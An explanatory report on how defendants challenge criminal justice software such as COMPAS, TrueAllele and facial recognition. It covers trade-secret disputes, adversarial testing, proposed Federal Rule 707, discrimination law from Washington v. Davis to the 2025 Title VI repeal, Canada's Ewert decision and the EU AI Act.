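A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Makers of risk scores and forensic software have used trade-secret claims to withhold their weights or code from defendants. They argue that a rival could copy years of work, and that companies would invest less in new programs if every criminal case could reveal how those programs work.

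In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he could not challenge COMPAS scores whose weights the company kept secret. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, in a case that arose from a drive-by shooting. The trial judge mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could see the scores and check the facts about him that went into them. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings, including one that the method is secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

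Checking the inputs can reveal a wrong answer on the form, but not a mistake in the formula. Dutch officials used the wrong weight for drug misuse in OxRec for years, and no offender could have discovered this by rereading his own answers. Governing's *Courtroom Algorithms Must Have Transparent Decision-Making* describes a prisoner, Rodriguez, who overturned a parole refusal that was based on a high COMPAS score. This required reverse engineering that few prisoners could repeat.

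### New Jersey's rulings on DNA software and facial recognition

New Jersey's courts have been more willing to order disclosure. Prosecutors in Hudson County wanted to use a TrueAllele result against Corey Pickett, and the trial judge refused to let his lawyers see the source code. The state's Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) explains that the ruling allowed an independent expert to examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. The court wrote that "software is not immune from error", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

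A defendant is entitled to source code only if the software is novel and the defence shows a particular need for the code, according to Ankney, in *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*. The defence's expert also works under a protective order, which limits what he can reveal. The order addresses much of the worry about copying, and courts already use such orders when companies sue each other over code. The requirement to show a need is harder on a poor defendant, because his lawyer may have to pay an expert to explain why the code matters before either of them has seen it.

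A state public defender argued Pickett's appeal, so a client without money can win. But Pickett had unusual support in briefs from two computer scientists and five organisations, including the Innocence Project and the ACLU. The ruling came three and a half years after his July 2017 indictment and settled only whether his expert could look at the code.

According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), facial recognition software matched Francisco Arteaga's mugshot to grainy footage of a 2019 armed robbery at a New Jersey mobile phone shop, and police had little other evidence. Arteaga said he had never been to the state. He asked for detailed information about the technology, and the trial judge refused in May 2022. The appeals court reversed that decision a year later (Mawla, 2023).

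The Arteaga ruling was important because police usually call a facial recognition result an investigative lead. Prosecutors then present only the witness who picked the suspect from a line-up, so the defence cannot demand a hearing on the software's reliability. One public defender told Jin and Salehi that most courts had rejected his attempts to extend such hearings to leads. The ruling did not grant defendants a reliability hearing either, but it gave them a way to learn how the search had led to them.

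New Jersey prosecutors tested the limits of the Arteaga ruling in a murder case against Tybear Miles. They conceded that police had used facial recognition but argued that the search was irrelevant, because an informant first identified Miles without it and three other people never saw photographs from it. The New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) applied Arteaga and left the disclosure order in place. Fasciale (2026) then wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles* on how much disclosure Miles should get. That June 2026 decision has replaced Arteaga as the state's leading authority on the question.

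The prosecutors' argument makes sense if the identifications were independent of the search, because a search that had no effect on the case cannot have misled a witness. But the defence needs at least the dates of the search and of each identification to check this, and only the police have them.

### Source code or performance tests

Many defenders of forensic software say it should be judged by running it on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known, not by reading its code. They argue that how neatly a program is written doesn't show whether its statistical model is sound or its answers are correct. In a New Jersey case involving STRmix, the state argued that the volume of such testing "truly speaks for itself" and complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program.

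Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider its Pickett ruling, saying the ruling relied on incorrect information and overlooked relevant evidence, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). STRmix (2021), a competing company, said that some of the briefs supporting Pickett also contained errors about its product. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, but their basic point about testing is sound. The false positive rates in the previous section came from running a program thousands of times, and nobody could have learned them by reading its code.

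Tests can still miss a rare fault. If a bug affects one mixture in 2,000, a study of 500 mixtures has a 78% chance of missing it. Someone who reads the code may notice the condition that triggers the bug and design a test for it. In 2016, an expert who gained access to New York's Forensic Statistical Tool found that it discarded data in some circumstances, which its published descriptions did not mention. Testing and reading the code therefore work best together, but a lawyer who can afford only one is usually better off with tests that resemble the client's case.

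### Adversarial testing

In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Rediet Abebe and colleagues proposed robust adversarial testing, in which the defence designs tests of the software used as evidence. A developer's validation study typically reports average performance over samples the developer chose. The defence would instead identify the conditions that could plausibly describe the evidence in the case and look for those under which the program's error rate is highest.

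Suppose a developer has compared 10,000 innocent people with DNA mixtures and found 20 false positives.

| Type of mixture | Comparisons | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two contributors, plenty of DNA | 9,500 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Three or more contributors, little DNA | 500 | 18 | 3.6% |
| All mixtures | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

The developer can truthfully report an error rate of 0.2%. But if the swab from the steering wheel contains a little DNA from four people, the relevant rate is 3.6%.

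The defence could abuse this method by searching until it finds a bad result. If the true error rate were 0.2% everywhere and an expert examined 100 different groups of 20 comparisons, about four groups would contain at least one error by chance, and each of those would have an apparent error rate of at least 5%. The expert should therefore choose the conditions before seeing the results, or confirm a bad result on new samples.

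Adversarial testing requires a working copy of the program but not its source code, so companies have less reason to claim a trade secret. It still costs money for samples, computer time and someone to run the tests. Some defendants cannot get a copy because companies have claimed that the working program is also a trade secret. Restrictive contracts can be just as big an obstacle. One person told Jin and Salehi about an agreement that, read strictly, would have barred an expert from telling the court about a flaw without the company's consent.

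### Finding and paying an expert

A poor defendant's lawyer usually has to ask a court for money to hire an expert. In one state, the court pays only when the case is over, so the lawyer has to find an expert willing to work for months before being paid. That state lets defenders make the request without prosecutors present. Elsewhere, making the request may mean explaining the defence's plan to prosecutors.

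Many of the people who understand a forensic program work for the company that sells it or a government laboratory that uses it. The few independent experts are overworked, according to several people Jin and Salehi interviewed. A richer defendant has to choose from the same small group but can pay a deposit at once, without a judge's approval.

Some lawyers never look for an expert. Interviewees described colleagues who saw DNA evidence in a file, assumed that the client was guilty and turned to the plea offer. In the example, the man accused of the car theft has been in jail for 210 days when his lawyer starts looking for an expert, and he could go home by pleading guilty.

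Better-funded public defender offices avoid part of this cost by employing their own technologists, who can answer a lawyer's question the same day. One defender called the difference "night and day". Other offices rely on a lawyer who understands the technology to translate between colleagues and analysts, and that lawyer sometimes gets no pay or time for the extra work.

### The hearing and the jury

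A reliability hearing takes days of preparation and expert testimony, and the defence must persuade a judge who may be reluctant to listen. Interviewees thought many judges deferred to police and prosecutors, and some judges treated a complex DNA mixture like a clean sample from one person. A defender in one place with appointed judges believed they feared not being reappointed if they rejected a tool the police wanted. These accounts are weak evidence about judges' motives, because lawyers who often lose such arguments may see bias where a judge simply found the evidence reliable.

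If software evidence reaches a jury, the defence must explain what its numbers mean. One interviewee said that jurors who hear a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion take it for certainty. Error rates are also hard to explain, because the two sides may disagree about what counts as an error. If a facial recognition system lists ten people and the offender is one of them, a prosecutor can call that a success, while a defence lawyer can point to the nine innocent people on the list.

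Several defenders said that when a judge granted access to the software or scheduled a serious challenge, prosecutors or the company often withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea. A lawyer has a duty to accept such an outcome if it is best for the client, but the work then does nothing for the next client. Suppose prosecutors use a program in 100 cases, defence lawyers win access in 10, and prosecutors drop the evidence in all 10. Those 10 defendants benefit, but the other 90 face evidence that nobody has tested, and the program's maker can still tell the next judge that no court has excluded its results.

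Prosecutors may have innocent reasons to withdraw software evidence. They may have enough other evidence, or think a minor case does not justify weeks of argument about code. Jin and Salehi's interviews cannot show whether prosecutors withdraw it for these reasons or to avoid scrutiny.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. The rule covers an analyst who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it may not cover a police officer who only presents the software's output. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to that output. A federal advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

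Public commenters disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a few commenters wanted to wait, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some feared that the rule would encourage the practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

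On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the rule but decided not to advance it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert unless other proof, such as convincing validation tests, showed that the output was reliable. It would also require notice to the other side. Under the draft's note, judges should consider whether a system's training data represent the people in the case and whether independent evaluators can access the system.

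The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

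Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution from Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School. Hearsay law generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would extend that ban and its exceptions to statements by AI. The committee had doubted that hearsay law could help, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin thinks hearsay law can still separate AI evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude.

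Even if adopted, Rule 707 would help few of the defendants described here. It would govern federal courts, and most prosecutions take place in state courts. It would not cover facial recognition that police used only as a lead, or a DNA result presented by an expert. It would also apply to both sides, so a public defender who used an inexpensive AI program to produce evidence of innocence would ordinarily have to pay for an expert to support it.

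### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representative Mark Takano first introduced in Congress in 2019, would have addressed more of the steps. The most recent version, which he and Dwight Evans introduced on 15 February 2024, would have abolished the trade-secret privilege in criminal cases in US courts. According to *Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill* (2024), from Takano's office, judges consistently side with developers, although Pickett's case is an exception.

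The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would have required prosecutors to give the defence the source code, a working copy, a history of bugs and a report on how the laboratory used the program. Under the bill, NIST would have set testing standards and tested the software itself, using realistic samples and checking for unequal effects by race and socioeconomic status. Courts could have admitted the results only if developers and users had given up any right to sue the defence for testing the program.

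Public tests by NIST would have spread the cost of testing among defendants. Fifty lawyers challenging the same program could have read one report on its error rate instead of each looking for an expert to measure it. Each would still have needed help applying the report to the case, and the bill included no money for defence experts. The bill never became law. AGORA lists the 2024 version as defunct, and its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it.

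### AI tools for public defenders

AI tools can reduce the cost of some steps in a challenge. JusticeText, for example, sells public defenders software that transcribes body camera and interrogation recordings and makes them searchable. A language model can explain an unfamiliar laboratory report, point out a likelihood ratio that suggests the lab used DNA software, and draft a request for records. It can also read code, which could reduce an expert's work.

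There is little evidence on whether this is narrowing the gap between public defenders and prosecutors, or between poor and rich defendants. Jin and Salehi finished their interviews in August 2023, before most lawyers had much experience with language models. Prosecutors can buy similar tools, including the charge-drafting tools described earlier. If both sides work twice as fast, a defender may receive twice as many cases.

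The steps that keep a defendant in jail longest also depend on other people. An AI tool can write a request for source code in a minute, but the company can refuse, and the judge may take months to rule. A protective order may bar the defence from uploading the code to an outside AI service. Faster pretrial release would help the man accused of the car theft more than an AI tool would, because he could refuse the plea offer without staying in jail while his lawyer waited for the records.

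## Discrimination law and criminal justice software

A defendant who cannot show that a score is wrong may still argue that it is discriminatory. In the county described earlier, a rule based on risk scores puts ankle monitors on Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants. Even if nobody disputed those figures, a Black defendant who challenged the gap under the US Constitution would probably lose, because he would have to prove that officials intended to treat Black people worse.

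### The intent requirement

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". Police recruits in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a written test of vocabulary and reading. Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants, and two rejected Black applicants argued that this violated their right to equal protection of the laws. Under the ruling, unequal results can help to prove a discriminatory purpose, but they are rarely enough alone. In this case, the department's efforts to recruit Black officers were evidence against such a purpose.

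The department had evidence that the police test related to performance in training, but not that it predicted who would be a good officer. The court accepted this evidence even under the stricter standards of employment law. Courts may similarly accept a risk score that predicts rearrest instead of crime.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the intent rule to sentencing. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study in which David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 murder cases. The table shows the share of defendants sentenced to death.

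| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

After adjusting for 39 nonracial factors, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black people. The court assumed the study was valid but ruled 5–4 against McCleskey. It held that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. To win against the state as a whole, he had to show that legislators kept the death penalty at least partly "because of" its effect on Black people, not merely "in spite of" it.

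### A risk score that omits race

Some of the court's reasons in McCleskey apply poorly to software. The Baldus study combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each of which heard different facts, and jurors cannot be made to explain their verdicts. A risk score applies one formula to everyone, and the county that chose the formula can explain its choice. Statistics about the formula therefore reveal more about how it treated a particular defendant than the Baldus study could about McCleskey's jury.

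But they do not prove intent. The county would reply that race is not an input and that it adopted the score because the score predicts rearrest. An email in which officials proposed adding neighbourhood as an input to catch more Black defendants would be strong evidence against the county, but few defendants will find such an email.

Officials may also keep using a tool after learning that it has unequal effects. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Gersen and colleagues, 2020) describes *Henderson v. Stensberg*, a Wisconsin lawsuit over the use of COMPAS in parole decisions. The plaintiff alleged that officials knew the program was biased against African Americans and would not pay for an upgrade to fix it. In March 2020, a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim against the company that makes COMPAS at that stage. Even if the allegation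 were true, officials who tolerated a known bias to save money would seem to have acted "in spite of" its effects rather than "because of" them.

Brenner and colleagues also consider borrowing a rule from jury selection. A prosecutor who appears to be removing jurors because of race must give a race-neutral explanation. A similar rule for risk scores would require the county to explain its use of the score, but the county can already answer that the score predicts rearrest. The rule would help defendants only if judges also asked whether another tool could predict rearrest as well with a smaller gap.

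### Poverty and *Bearden v. Georgia*

Poor defendants have even less protection. When a government explicitly treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that its policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling reason. A rule that treats poor people worse usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the person challenging it must show that there is none. Adding a point to a defendant's risk score for being Black would therefore almost certainly be unconstitutional, while adding one for being unemployed would probably be upheld if unemployed people were rearrested more often.

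The court explained in Davis that it was cautious partly because a constitutional rule based on effects might invalidate many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people and the average Black person more than richer white people. A footnote cited one scholar who thought such a rule might invalidate bail schedules, which set a standard price for release.

*Bearden*, the 1983 case about an unpaid fine, is an important exception. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Bearden v. Georgia*, the court considered what interest was at stake, how severely the policy affected it, how rationally the policy served its purpose, and whether there were alternatives. Before revoking probation for nonpayment, a judge must ask why the person did not pay. If the person made genuine efforts to find the money, the judge must consider other punishments and can order jail only if those would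 be inadequate.

Some courts apply the rule to more than fines. Colorado's supreme court applies it to any probation condition a person lacks the money to meet, according to the Colorado Bar Association's summary of the ruling, *Sharrow v People* (2019). Suppose a probationer has to live at an approved address and loses his flat because he cannot pay the rent. Before imprisoning him, a Colorado judge must decide whether he broke the condition wilfully or did not try hard enough to comply. If neither is true, the judge can imprison him only if other punishments would be inadequate, as under *Bearden*.

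It is less clear whether *Bearden* forbids giving points for poverty. Starr's argument relies on the court's refusal to treat Bearden's poverty as proof that he was dangerous. But Justice O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, also agreed that it is wise to consider "all relevant factors" at sentencing, including work history and finances. A county could argue that unemployment is only one factor among many. A defendant's best answer would be a case like that of the two men with the same record, one of whom moved into a higher risk band because of five points for the effects of losing a job.

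The claim is stronger against cash bail, where lack of money can be the only reason a person is in jail. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled against Harris County, Texas, for automatically jailing misdemeanour defendants who could not pay. The same court decided in 2023 that federal judges should generally leave such disputes to state courts, so the claim may now be harder to bring in the federal courts it oversees.

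### Title VI before and after 2025

Congress can prohibit more than the Constitution does. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many police departments and courts. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but from 1966, Justice Department regulations also barred recipients from using methods that had a discriminatory effect. The regulations did not cover discrimination by wealth.

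Complainants did not have to prove intent under those regulations. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program explains that proving disparate impact generally requires extensive statistical evidence that a particular policy caused significant harm to a protected group. If the policy has a legitimate aim, the complainant must also identify a less discriminatory way to achieve it. In the ankle-monitor example, the complainant would show that the score led to twice the rate of monitoring among Black defendants. The county would show that people with high scores were rearrested more often. The complainant might then argue that monitoring only defendants charged with violence would prevent as much serious crime with a smaller racial gap.

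In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the effects regulations. They could still sue for intentional discrimination, but only federal agencies could act on unequal effects alone. A defendant could complain to the Justice Department, which might or might not investigate.

President Trump set out to end disparate-impact liability in *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an order of 23 April 2025. He told agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to begin repealing the Title VI effects rules. He described the liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. This was an exaggeration because complainants had to prove what caused the difference and, if the policy had a legitimate aim, offer an alternative.

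The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its disparate impact regulations on 10 December 2025, without inviting public comment. It argued that Title VI authorises it to ban only intentional discrimination, and that liability for unequal results pushes agencies to balance outcomes by race. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports a similar change at the Department of Health and Human Services in July.

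An unintended racial gap caused by a county's risk score no longer violates the Justice Department's Title VI rules. The change may have only a modest practical effect, because the department describes its enforcement since Sandoval as "minimal and sporadic". It reported just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its funding recipients from 2020 to 2024, not all of them about disparate impact, compared with about 21,600 grants and other awards over four years. But the old rules also gave counties a reason to check a tool for such gaps before anyone complained.

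Racial data can still serve as evidence of intent, and the department kept a rule that recipients should have such data available. It has not been entirely consistent about checking for unequal effects. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance had recommended that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

A later administration could try to restore the regulations, although courts might now agree that the statute doesn't allow them. Some states have their own laws against discriminatory effects. Illinois banned such effects in state and local government programmes in 2003 and lets private individuals sue. Residents used that law to challenge how Chicago distributed its police officers, which they said led to slower emergency responses in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The 2025 order directed the attorney general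 to look for grounds to override such state laws.

### Huq's test of racial stratification

Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues that constitutional law is poorly suited to these tools because it focuses on racist motives and explicit racial categories. He also thinks that technical fairness measures often fail to track the consequences that matter. He would instead judge a tool by whether it worsens racial stratification over the long term, measured by the net burden it places on a minority group. That burden includes harm to people who were never arrested, such as the children of prisoners.

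Suppose a county must decide whether to detain 100 Black defendants. Detention would cost each defendant and his family $20,000 in lost wages, housing and childcare. Each crime the defendants would commit if released would cost its victim $40,000, and all the victims would be Black.

| | 30 crimes prevented | 60 crimes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of detention | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Harm to victims avoided | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
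| Net effect on Black residents | $0.8 million loss | $0.4 million gain |

With these invented figures, detention would pass the test only if it prevented more than 50 crimes. Comparing false positive rates between races would not show this, because such a comparison leaves out the harm of detention and the harm to victims.

Huq's measure includes crime victims as well as defendants, which is an advantage over comparing error rates. But someone would have to weigh a month without a parent against a robbery, and long-term effects on a neighbourhood are hard to estimate. The measure also does not address harm to poor white defendants. It is a proposal for evaluating tools and does not change what a defendant has to prove in court.

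### Separate thresholds for each race

A county might try to narrow the racial gap by detaining Black defendants only above a 60% risk and white defendants above 40%. This would probably be unlawful. A white defendant jailed at 45% could point to a written rule that would have released him if he were Black, so he wouldn't need to prove a hidden motive. The county would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the standard the Supreme Court applied in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

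The county's best argument would be that it was correcting for discriminatory arrests. The Department of Justice accepts that, in limited circumstances, the Constitution permits a government to adopt narrowly tailored remedies for its own identified discrimination. But the county would need to show how far past discrimination had distorted its records, and few counties have that evidence. A model that used race to discount unreliable arrests would face the same difficulty.

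Under discrimination law, a Black defendant harmed by a race-neutral score must prove that officials intended the harm, but a county must justify a race-based correction when a white defendant harmed by it challenges it.

Raising the cut-off for everyone, or ignoring drug arrests, is legally safer because the same rule applies to every defendant. An opponent could still argue that the county made the change for a racial purpose. In 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear such a challenge to a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy, leaving in place a ruling for the school.

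One advantage of the weak protection for poverty is that a county could probably set a higher detention threshold for defendants who would lose a job or home if jailed, because a rule based on wealth normally needs only a rational justification. That would address the earlier objection that a single threshold ignores how much more detention harms some people than others.

### Canada's Ewert decision

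In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put more of the burden on the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving life sentences, challenged five tools that staff used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked properly for Indigenous people. A misleading score could affect a prisoner's security level, his access to programmes and his chance of parole.

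Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The court ruled that the service had broken this duty because it had known about concerns over the tools since 2000 but had continued to use them without adequate research. Ewert had to show a credible concern about the tools, but did not have to prove that they overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The service then had to show that it had taken reasonable steps to investigate.

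Ewert's constitutional claims failed, including his claim of unequal treatment, because the court lacked evidence that the tools actually disadvantaged Indigenous prisoners. The court declared that the prison service had broken the law but did not ban the tools or order new decisions about Ewert. The ruling was still valuable because the prison service, unlike a prisoner, had the records and money to run a validation study.

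### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the organisations that develop and use AI systems, so authorities can enforce it without waiting for a defendant to prove discrimination. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and it generally doesn't cover forecasts about places.

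An AI system that assesses the risk of reoffending is classed as "high-risk" if it does not fall under the ban. Before the system is used, its provider must document how it controls risks, checks its data for bias and ensures accuracy. A public body that uses the system must provide human oversight and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Providers mostly assess their own compliance, and regulators can later demand the evidence.

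These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, unless a significant redesign triggers the duties earlier. OxRec has been in use since 2018, so it might qualify for the 2030 deadline, but retraining it could make the duties apply sooner.

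OxRec has these duties only if it is an AI system, which the law defines partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. The Dutch inspectorate concluded that OxRec qualifies because its developers used Swedish prisoners' records to calculate how each factor relates to reoffending, which the inspectorate regarded as machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues find this reasoning plausible but not conclusive. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. In this method, people choose the factors and how they combine, and the calculation only sets their weights, whereas a neural network can discover combinations that nobody specified.

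Computer scientists also use the term machine learning for some methods as simple as OxRec's, so that distinction doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission's guidelines seem to favour a broad definition, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will make the final decision. Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad reading could bring everyday statistics in education and medicine under the law, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect a person's liberty.

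The inspectorate decided that three other Dutch tools, for sex offenders, were not AI because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this distinction, because those tools also rest on statistical research. They add that a form completed on paper is not a "machine-based" system. Two defendants could therefore get equally harmful scores from similar formulas but have different protection, depending on whether the officer used a computer or a paper form.

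### State laws on validation and disclosure

Some US states require pretrial agencies to test or disclose their risk tools, whether or not anyone has proved discrimination.

| State law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the data and records used to build and validate the tool; no trade-secret claim to block a party's access in a criminal case |
| California, 2019 | A validation study at least every three years and publication of the tool's factors and weights |
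| New York, in force since 2020 | A design that keeps results free from discrimination, regular validation, and public access to studies and data on request |

In California and New York, the agency must produce evidence that the tool works. Idaho mainly requires disclosure, so a defendant there may still need an expert to find a fault. Requiring repeated validation on local cases is useful because the PSA performed quite differently for Black defendants in Cook County than in Kentucky. But a validation study can confirm that a tool predicts rearrest without showing that it predicts crime or improves decisions.

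New York's ban on discriminatory results is the strongest of these requirements as written. But it does not specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use, so an agency and a defendant could each cite one that supports their side.

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 departs more directly from McCleskey. It lets a defendant use statistics to show that people of his race in the county receive longer sentences than others who committed similar offences, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. If he shows a significant difference, prosecutors must give race-neutral reasons for it that do not reflect systemic bias. A prosecutor who cites longer criminal records may therefore face an argument about how police created them. The act covers charges, convictions and sentences, so it does not directly help a defendant who objects to wearing an ankle monitor before trial.
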